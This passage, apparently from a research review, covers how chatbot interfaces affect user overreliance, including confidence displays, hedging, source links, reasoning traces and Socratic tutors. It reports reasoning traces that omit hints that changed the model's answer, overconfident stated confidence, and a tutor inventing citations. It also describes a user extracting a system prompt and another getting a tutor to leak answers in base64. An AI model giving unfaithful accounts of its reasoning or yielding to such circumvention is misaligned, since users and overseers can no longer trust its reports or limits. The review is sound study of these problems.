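No display improved accuracy or helped people tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones; the differences in how well they did so could be due to chance. Shading single words made people agree with the chatbot more often, whether it was right or wrong (73.0% of the time overall, against 67.4% with no display). Perhaps people find a page reassuring when most of its words are unshaded.

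People shown the diagram clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. Since accuracy stayed about the same, either the diagram was roughly as useful as the checks it replaced or those checks did little to improve accuracy. The second seems likely, because the control group checked often and still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

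These results can't be attributed to the level of detail alone, because the three displays also differed in how they looked and in how the researchers obtained the scores. Nobody had made sure that the scores were well calibrated, and the same displays might have worked with better ones. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more correct answers.

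An alternative is to give users a short list of things to check. U-Lens, a research prototype, flags doubtful details, sentences and passages in a long answer, and statements that seem to conflict with each other. It ranks them by how likely they are to lack factual support. Clicking on one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. To rank facts, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model on 7,059 pieces of text from 150 AI answers, which another AI had checked against the web.

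A study of the U-Lens display asked 18 people to check an AI-written text before passing it on to a teammate, with a limit of five checks each. With U-Lens, participants used an average of 0.13 checks on statements that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They also finished faster with U-Lens (22 minutes against 29) and found the work less demanding. They correctly judged 72.5% of the statements they checked with U-Lens and 62.5% with the simpler display, but this difference was not statistically significant in such a small study.

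Both displays used the same statistical model for facts, so much of the improvement in choosing what to check probably came from the interface. But those accuracy figures cover only the statements people chose to check. One participant said that if an error appeared in a sentence U-Lens hadn't marked, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Others read the unmarked text less carefully or felt they had handed over part of their thinking.

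### Hedged wording

Chatbots can also express doubt in their ordinary wording. People respond strongly to it, according to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which measured how often they relied on an answer introduced by different phrases:

| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
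| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. Still, "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, did as well as "I'm fairly sure it's". People seem to take a plain answer as a fairly confident one.

Models, however, hedge sparingly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research in which models tended to sound helpful and decisive rather than express doubt. In a 2023 study it cites, models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. When models do hedge, readers may misinterpret the hedge. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) found that models and people use such phrases differently.

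In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of hedging on 404 people answering medical questions. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges, such as "there is uncertainty, but", were less effective. The rise in accuracy suggests that people did more than become suspicious of everything, at least with these questions and hedges.

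The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues shows that the placement of hedges matters a great deal. In its second part, 210 people read recordings of someone instructing an AI that couldn't show which piece it had placed. Participants decided whether to accept each move, and only about 36% of the moves were right. One group saw the AI's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. Other groups saw a precise description of the piece, with or without hedges. In one version, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In another, they added a hedge whenever the model's stated beliefs were spread widely enough over the pieces.

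| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 1 |
| Precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 22 |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37 |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 35 |

People shown well-placed hedges separated right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty mostly just led people to accept fewer moves. These hedges appeared on 42 moves, 13 of which were right. People accepted the right ones 49% of the time, compared with 87% among people who saw the description alone. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that had no hedge (62% against 56%), perhaps because hedges elsewhere made an unhedged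 message seem safer. Overall, the gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves fell from 22 points to 10. That drop was not statistically significant, but these hedges were clearly worse than the well-placed ones.

This is what one would expect, because the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on the moves used in this part of the study, no better than chance at telling wrong moves from right ones. The well-placed hedges show what people could do with a very good signal, but no product has the right answers in advance.

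The precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right moves unchanged. It did this without a confidence estimate, by giving people something to compare with the instruction.

### Source links that people may not open

Chatbots also give people many links to sources they can check. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six models questions about the news and told them to cite their sources. The models included at least one link in 85% to 98% of their responses, but a model's citation rate was a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, Perplexity averaged 9 citations per answer, Google's AI Overviews 13, and ChatGPT 27, which is more than most people will read to check one answer.

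Users may not open any of the sources a chatbot cites. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students use nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, yet the students hovered over about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, including with systems whose references were less accurate. The sample is tiny, but these students had been asked to evaluate accuracy, and people using a chatbot for their own purposes may well check less. In Warren and colleagues' survey, by contrast, people named reviewing sources as one of their main ways of checking.

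A link can also increase trust even if nobody opens it. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said links made it seem as though the AI had done research. In their experiment, people trusted answers with source icons more than answers with percentages, although the icons were part of a screenshot and could not be clicked.

Sources have a better record than most confidence displays. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Warren and colleagues, summarising the same experiment, report that people who checked the sources were better at telling when they could rely on the AI, though some overreliance remained. People who check sources may be more careful to begin with, which would explain part of the difference.

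Readers who open a link can still make a bad decision. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, one participant said they checked carefully through web searches and were very confident in the results, but they got only half of the questions right. The linked page may be too technical for the reader, or it may not support the claim.

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to show the relevant source passage next to the claim, preferably in a panel that unfolds within the answer. The researchers cite a 2026 fact-checking study in which people engaged more with evidence presented this way. Readers can compare a short quotation with a claim in seconds, and they can notice a mismatch without knowing the right answer.

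## Interfaces that show the model's reasoning

When nobody has published an answer to a question, such as a new physics problem, a source link can't settle it, and the user has to judge the argument itself. Many chatbots show some account of how they reached their answer. These accounts take four forms, which are easy to confuse because they can all read like someone working through a problem. Suppose a chatbot calculates that a ball dropped from 50 metres lands after 3.2 seconds.

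- The reasoning trace is the text the model generates before its answer. It can run to thousands of words, with false starts and repeated checks of the arithmetic.
- A summary condenses the trace, for instance to "worked out the fall time from the height and gravity".
- A one-sided explanation, written after the answer, argues that the answer is right. It might cite the formula for free fall.
- A for-and-against explanation, also written afterwards, argues both that the answer is right and that it is wrong. It might add that the formula ignores air resistance.

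OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries of their models' reasoning rather than the full traces, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). DeepSeek makes the full traces of its R1 model available, so researchers often use R1 to study how people read them.

### Whether the text reflects what produced the answer

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as someone's suggestion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

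Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the least faithful model acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and the most faithful 89.9%. Earlier research that Young cites found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1. The figures depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

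A keyword search found a larger gap. About 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Someone who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint, even when the trace mentions it. Young did not test whether summaries of the traces keep that information.

Faithfulness may also fall as companies train models to get more answers right. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

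A trace can faithfully show how a model reached its answer even when the answer is wrong. If the model uses the wrong formula and the trace shows this, only a reader who knows the right formula will notice the problem. An explanation written afterwards may reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer but still draw attention to a weak step. Faithfulness matters a great deal to someone investigating how a model behaves, but someone deciding whether to accept an answer mainly needs text they can check.

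### Do traces persuade or inform?

Palod and colleagues tested all four forms on people who mostly could not check the answers. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them physics, chemistry and maths problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Five groups of 25 people each saw R1's answers to eight problems, half of them wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the trace, a summary, a one-sided explanation or a for-and-against explanation. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

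The paper reports each group's accuracy and the share of right answers it accepted (*r₊*). Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy (*A*) is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The share of wrong answers accepted is therefore

r₋ = 1 + r₊ − 2A

For people who saw traces, this gives 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or about 55%. The paper also reports these rates directly, and its figures differ from the calculated ones by at most about one percentage point.

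| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 8 | 53.8% |
| Summary | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12 | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 17 | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 21 | 60.4% |
| For-and-against explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw for-and-against explanations, though they accepted answers more readily. Compared with people who saw only the answer, they accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often and wrong ones 2 points more often. This widened the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers from 8 points to 21, the same as with for-and-against explanations. These results don't support the paper's conclusion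 that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only for-and-against explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The groups are also too small to rank the designs. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points. The 6-point advantage of for-and-against explanations over the answer alone is smaller than that. The difference in accuracy (60.4% against 53.8%) is only a little larger than its standard error of about 5 points. Only the increases in right answers accepted, with traces and with one-sided explanations, are about twice their standard error. Even that overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats eight judgments by the same person as independent. The paper gives no significance tests for these comparisons.

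Participants' ratings of the traces give better evidence of persuasion. After each problem, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. These figures imply that participants who found a trace helpful accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. With traces they found unhelpful, the rates were about 53% and 22%.

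Traces that seem clear may well persuade people. However, people who had already spotted a mistake would probably also rate the trace unhelpful, so the rating may result from their judgment rather than cause it.

As with forcing functions, the better design depends on the model's accuracy. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would make the correct judgment 73% of the time with traces and 66% with for-and-against explanations. For-and-against explanations would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true when the answer is a drug dose, but it is unlikely for most homework questions.

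### Making a trace easier to inspect

Raw traces are long and repetitive, so an obvious improvement is to organise them. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model divide its solution into self-contained steps. Each step includes its goal, premises and partial result, so a user can check it without keeping the whole solution in mind. Clicking on a premise highlights the earlier steps it depends on. If a user finds a mistake, they write a correction at that step, and the model keeps everything before it and regenerates the rest.

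In an online experiment, 80 people checked a model's solutions to four school-level maths problems, two of which were wrong. Those shown the structured steps rated the system more useful than those shown an ordinary step-by-step solution (5.83 against 5.43 on a seven-point scale) and easier to use (6.09 against 5.69). Both differences were statistically significant.

People with structured steps were no better at the task, judging 62% of the answers correctly compared with 68% for people with the ordinary solution. Among those who recognised at least one mistake, feedback led to a correct answer 36% of the time with structured steps and 60% with the ordinary solution. Neither difference was significant. But only 13 of the 37 people with structured steps recognised any mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with the ordinary solution. That difference could also be due to chance, but it gives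 no sign that the structure helped.

Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefit. A step that makes sense on its own has to repeat its context, and the structured solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones. The model solved about 95% of problems in either format, so the structure did not make its answers worse.

ReTrace, a research prototype, keeps the full trace but lets users start from an overview. A second model groups R1's text into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it, and writes a short summary of each. Users can click through to the original text. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared two visual versions with the raw trace in a study of 18 people. People described the model's strategy better with the visual versions (a median score of 1.5 out of 2, against 1 for the raw text), and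 all but one preferred a visual version. Some were surprised by how much of the trace was spent rechecking an answer the model had already found.

The study can't show whether this helps people catch mistakes, because its problems were too easy. With the raw trace, 17 of 18 people correctly judged whether the final answer was right, which left almost no room for improvement. Understanding what a model did helps people learn from it or debug it, but doesn't necessarily let them know whether the answer is right.

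Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, did test whether people could find mistakes. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They planted a single mistake in some of the solutions. The table covers the three formats the 50 participants liked best.

| Format | Preferred by | Planted mistakes located | False alarms |
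|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

Plain text did best, although slightly more people preferred the plan. Participants most often said the series of smaller problems made mistakes easiest to locate, yet it produced the most false alarms. Each format received at most 50 judgments, divided between correct and flawed solutions, so a few people could account for the differences in false alarms, but the difference between plain text and the plan in locating mistakes is much larger. The formats also differed in length and wording, so structure may not fully explain the results.

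Lim et al. and Schröppel both find that people's opinions of a format poorly predict how well they check the model's work with it, so people may like a display that doesn't help them.

### Which flaws people miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people an AI's moral judgment of a situation described in a picture and a short text. Each person read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. The researchers left some explanations intact and gave each of the others one of three flaws: a missing premise, a contradiction or an invented detail.

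People noticed 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the missing premises. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the intact explanations. Readers can see a contradiction on the page, but to spot a gap they have to know what should be there. Some missing premises may also have seemed too obvious to mention. That would make the low figure less worrying, but gaps were the most common flaw in the unedited reasoning of the six models the researchers examined.

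People who missed a flaw in the AI's explanation trusted the AI almost as much as people who read an intact one (3.12 against 3.23 out of 7), while those who noticed a flaw rated their trust at 1.99. People who agreed with the AI's verdict were also less likely to report a flaw, which suggests that readers may not scrutinize even a faithful trace closely if they agree with its conclusion.

A second AI could check the reasoning for the user, but it may miss the same kind of error. Six models that checked explanations found 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing premises. Asking one model specifically about missing premises raised its detection rate to 90%, but it also flagged half of the intact explanations.

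Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. People reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, while their trust stayed about the same. The researchers take this to mean that confident wording makes people less likely to notice flaws. However, all three averages are below the rate for flawed explanations alone, which was about 58%, so they seem to include intact explanations too. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms.

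Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, provide clearer evidence that written reasoning can persuade without informing. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise recognises specific effort, so "good job" alone is not enough. An AI gave participants verdicts that were right 80% of the time, sometimes with a written explanation. The table gives the rates with and without that explanation, and the gap is calculated from the other figures.

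| Group and display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap (points) | Accuracy | Time per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, verdict only | 79.4% | 66.0% | 13 | 70.3% | 5.9 s |
| Tutors, verdict and reasoning | 84.4% | 75.0% | 9 | 72.6% | 10.3 s |
| Lay people, verdict only | 86.6% | 75.5% | 11 | 74.2% | 6.9 s |
| Lay people, verdict and reasoning | 88.5% | 79.7% | 9 | 74.8% | 11.9 s |

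Written reasoning made both groups accept more advice, whether right or wrong, and slightly narrowed the gap between how often they accepted each. Across all the displays, its effects on overreliance and underreliance were statistically significant, but its effect on accuracy was not. Highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's message had no significant effect on overreliance or underreliance.

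The tutors overrelied on the AI less than lay people did, but they also rejected more of its good advice and were slightly less accurate overall. No group reached the 80% accuracy that the AI achieved alone. The high overreliance figures include many mistakes that people might have made anyway, since people without the AI gave the same wrong answer slightly more than half the time.

Other experiments found similar effects. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that explanations could increase reliance in the 2025 experiment on sources by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. Explanations and sources could also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it, though people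 finished faster.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

The idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, is also the most useful theory of when explanations do help. A simple version shows what it predicts. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong and *B* the cost of accepting a wrong answer. Let *s* be the effort of solving the problem alone and *c* the effort of checking the explanation, both in the same units as *B*. If solving and checking both reveal the truth, an explanation prevents mistakes when

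c < pB < s

Explanations reduce overreliance only when solving the problem takes more effort than *pB* and checking the answer takes less. If solving takes less than *pB*, people will catch the mistake without an explanation. If checking takes more than *pB*, they will accept the answer without checking.

The researchers tested the idea with mazes. An AI that was right 80% of the time named one of four exits, and in some conditions the interface highlighted its path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Highlighting did not notably change overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50, which take much longer to solve. When the interface gave the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong answers as much as they did with no explanation. The list contains the same information as the highlighted path, but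 following it through a maze is slow.

In the most obvious version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

The account also implies that explanations must become faster to check as models improve, or people will have good reason to ignore them. Suppose accepting a wrong answer wastes an hour of work. Checking an answer is then worth up to six minutes if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but only 36 seconds if it is wrong 1% of the time.

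Several newer results fit this account. Schröppel's structured steps were supposed to make checking easier, but they made the text three times as long, although he did not measure the effort of checking it. A missing premise is hard to detect because the reader has to reconstruct the argument. A confident tone doesn't change the effort of checking, but it could lower the reader's estimate of *p*.

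The tutoring experiment only partly fits this account. People took about seven seconds to judge the praise without AI, and 10 to 12 seconds with the AI's verdict and reasoning. The account predicts that an explanation won't reduce overreliance if reading it takes longer than doing the task, but it doesn't predict that overreliance will rise. People evidently spent time on the explanations and came away more convinced.

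The difference probably depends on how easily users can spot a wrong explanation. In the mazes, a wrong path always went through a wall, so anyone who followed it would find the mistake. But a language model can write a plausible defence of a wrong verdict with no visible flaw, and reading it carefully then only exposes the user to a good argument for the wrong answer. The account assumes that checking an explanation reveals the truth, which is not the case for much written reasoning.

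The results of Palod and colleagues are harder to explain. Most of their participants couldn't check the answers, yet traces seemed to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Among people who said they had no idea how to solve a problem, accuracy was 58.9% with traces and 46.7% with the answer alone. The groups are small, so this difference may be due to chance. Alternatively, people may be able to tell from a messy trace that something is wrong, even if they can't follow the physics. By calculation, about 56% of answers were wrong when people found the trace unhelpful, compared with 45% when they found it helpful. This is only a weak clue to whether an answer is right, and a tidy summary of the trace might remove it.

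To reduce overreliance, designers can use explanations that give users something to compare with the case in front of them. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a study of how people override AI predictions, found that listing the features behind a prediction increased overreliance, while showing similar examples led to better decisions and helped people achieve complementary performance. This may be because people could judge for themselves how well the examples matched.

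## Socratic modes and tools that withhold answers

A Socratic mode withholds the answer, whereas forcing steps, confidence displays and reasoning traces accompany an answer that the user can accept or reject. Companies offer these modes mainly to students, who may agree with every step of a correct solution and still be unable to solve the next problem. Most trials therefore measure how well people later perform without the AI, rather than how much wrong advice they accept.

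*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) includes a session in which an AI tutor's questions helped a participant correct an equation. The participant had to write an equation for a rectangular dog yard with 500 feet of fencing, where one side of length *x* has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. They wrote x + 2y = 500, which leaves out a whole side. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant correctly answered 2x + 2y. The tutor then asked how the gate changed the total. The participant went back to the first equation, explaining that the side with the gate didn't need a fence. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just a 10-foot section, and the participant wrote the correct equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

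The second question revealed the misunderstanding behind the mistake. The third nearly gave the answer away because it also mentioned subtracting the 10-foot opening, but a vaguer hint might have left the participant stuck.

### How a Socratic mode is built

The simplest method is to tell the model how to behave. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025, runs on instructions that the company wrote with teachers and other experts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, obtained them by asking ChatGPT for its prompt. He got the same text in several ways, so it is probably genuine. The firmest rule, written in capitals, is "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM." The model is also supposed to find out the user's goals and school level, build on what the user already knows, proceed in small steps and check that the user can restate an idea.

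Instructions are easy to write and change, but a model may not follow them when a user pushes back. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor Pisan built for university programming courses. He argues that a single prompt can't reliably make a model warm, factually careful and Socratic while stopping it from revealing the answer, because these aims conflict when a frustrated student demands a solution. In one real conversation, a user got the model to write the answer in base64, an encoding that looks like gibberish but is easy to decode.

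Models that are not instructed to withhold answers reveal a great deal in their first reply. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, analysed 10,512 questions that Chinese schoolchildren had put to an educational platform. Every model they tested, whatever its size, named key scientific terms in more than 96% of its first replies. If a child asks why plants need sunlight, "photosynthesis" counts as a key term.

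That figure appears to describe models that had no instructions to withhold answers. It also counts naming a term as a leak, but a child who hears the word "photosynthesis" still has to learn what it means, and is unlikely to reach a word they have never heard through questions alone.

A second method is to train the model to guide. Wang and colleagues first had a small model imitate 797 tutoring conversations, about half of them synthetic. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight replies to each prompt and software adjusted it towards the ones with the highest reward:

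R = α·R_cog + β·R_eng − γ·R_dir

*R_cog* is higher when a reply calls for more advanced thinking than the child's question did, on a six-level scale from remembering to creating. *R_eng* measures features that tend to keep children asking, such as analogies and open questions. *R_dir* is the share of key terms that the reply reveals before the child has used them. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts.

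The researchers tested each tutor on 30 new questions, with another AI playing the child. A conversation succeeded if the simulated child stated the main idea and the tutor never named a key term.

| Tutor | Successful conversations | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, no Socratic instructions | 0% | 96.7% |
| Small model, Socratic instructions | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Small model after imitation | 50.0% | 26.7% |
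| Small model after reinforcement learning, leaks penalised | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Small model after reinforcement learning, leaks not penalised | 63.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-plus, Socratic instructions and limits on key terms | 40.0% | 6.7% |

Training helped, but clear instructions also helped considerably. Qwen-plus, a model available through an API, leaked least without any special training, though it led the simulated child to the idea less often than the best trained model did. Penalising leaks during training seemed to backfire, perhaps because it taught the model to avoid scientific vocabulary in general. However, the test used only 30 conversations, and the difference in leaks between the two versions amounts to three of them. The engagement score also rewards surface features, so a model could learn to ask questions that sound curious but don't help the child reach the idea.

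Pisan uses a third method, which checks replies before the student sees them. His system grades help on eight levels, from encouragement to a complete solution. Intermediate levels include a leading question about the next step, a description of the approach in words, and a code outline with gaps. For each reply, ordinary software sets the maximum level based on the student's record. It never reads the student's messages, so students can't raise the limit by arguing. A detector then removes solution code, and a second model compares risky drafts with the limit. If a draft exceeds the limit, the tutor rewrites it once. If the detector still finds solution code, the student gets a stock reply.

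The detector misses code that the tutor splits across blocks, translates into another programming language or describes in plain words. The checking model can also be too strict. In the first test, it demanded changes to 43% of the replies to simulated students who were honestly asking for help. Fixing one problem tended to expose another. Once the tutor stopped showing partial code, it began naming the exact bug in words, such as by telling a student to replace "less than or equal" with "less than". An instruction to base claims on course material led the tutor to invent citations.

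In the last round of tests, the tutor never exceeded its limit and the checker never interfered with an honest request. But each round had only about two dozen messages from scripted students, and Pisan had tuned the system on similar ones. A tutor that exceeded its limit one time in ten would still get through 24 messages without a breach about 8% of the time. Pisan hasn't yet tested whether students learn more with the system.

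A fourth method controls when the tutor appears. In the experiment by Asher and colleagues, the chat opened only after people had submitted an equation. If they hadn't found the right one after six replies, the tutor gave them the answer and explained it. This prevents people from asking for help before they have tried, and limits how long the questioning lasts. It works best where software can recognise a wrong answer, which is easy for an equation and hard for an essay. A student in a hurry can also type anything to get past the first step.

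### Tutors that wait for students to ask

The best-known trial of a tutor that withholds answers took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) followed nearly 1,000 students over four maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems, then took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT-4, either as a plain chatbot or as a tutor that gave hints but not the solution.

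In the table, the score for each of the two AI groups is the score of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the version that group used.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% (48% higher) | 26.7% (17% lower) |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5% (127% higher) | 31.7% (no significant difference) |

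Students with the plain chatbot most often just asked it for the answer. They did worse on the exam than students without AI but did not think they had. Students with the tutor thought they had done better, but they had not.

Besides withholding answers, the tutor differed from the plain chatbot in the information it received. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, includes both prompts. For a problem about parallel lines, the plain chatbot received the problem, a request to tutor the student and an instruction to follow the student's instructions carefully. The tutor also received the correct equation, the steps leading to it, a mistake students might make with the slope, and advice on how to respond. Teachers at the school had written solutions and notes like these for the practice problems. GPT-4 needed them because it gave the right answer only 51% of the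 time when simply asked for it.

This extra material seems to explain the tutor's advantage during practice. Bastani and colleagues estimated how each version's effect varied with GPT-4's error rate on a problem. On problems where the plain chatbot made no mistakes, they estimated that it raised practice scores by about 36 percentage points and the tutor by about 34. Most of the gap between 48% and 127% probably exists because the tutor had the right answers and the plain chatbot often did not, so the gap is poor evidence for withholding answers.

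The chatbot's wrong answers explain less of the damage to exam scores. If students had learned its faulty reasoning, they should have done worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems it tended to get wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this and concluded that students had copied answers without learning from them. Withholding answers would prevent such copying. But the teachers' notes may also have made the tutor's hints more useful, so the trial can't show that withholding answers alone protected exam scores. Students who used the tutor also did no better on the exam than those who used books and notes.

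OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from a trial of study mode with over 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some had access to one of two versions of study mode, while the others used Google Search, YouTube and similar resources with AI summaries turned off. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher. In neuroscience, their scores were not clearly different, though technical problems had reduced their study time.

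No group in the microeconomics study used ordinary ChatGPT, so the study can't separate the effect of guiding questions from the effect of having a capable AI to ask. The students might have done as well with direct explanations, or they might have done worse, as in the Turkish trial. OpenAI was also testing its own product and had not finished its analysis.

Students may not use such a tutor at all. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in maths used their remedial lessons to practise on Khan Academy, a platform with videos and exercises. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and withheld answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included practice software without an AI tutor.

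The grades with Khan Academy gained about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year and 0.08 in the second year. A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and a gain of 0.06 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasises a larger gain of 0.14 in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. This is the estimated effect of a full year of participation for students who stayed in the remedial programme. All three figures measure the effect of the whole package, and Oreopoulos and Low note that earlier research found similar gains from Khan Academy without AI.

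Students made little use of the tutor. In the second year, 96% of the students whose records the researchers could examine messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of the days they practised. When students made a mistake in an exercise, the median student turned to the tutor 17% of the time. The messages themselves were mostly brief:

| What students sent | Share of messages |
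|---|---|
| A short answer to Khanmigo's question, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% |

A tutor that asks short questions will get short answers, so short answers are not necessarily a bad sign. But few students started a mathematical conversation themselves. One asked for the answer, saying they had already got the question wrong and there was no point doing it again. After Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in January 2026, students wrote to the tutor after about the same share of mistakes as before.

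Among students who used the program, those who mastered more skills each week improved more on the maths test. Once the researchers took skill mastery into account, the number of chats made no difference. Students chose how much to chat, so this result doesn't prove that the tutor was useless, but it fits with how little tutoring took place. The whole program cost about $15 per student per year, so even a small gain may be worth it.

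The most discouraging result comes from the University of Maryland. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The researchers randomly chose which instructors would have an AI tutor on their course websites. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was only marginally significant. Students with access also took part less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

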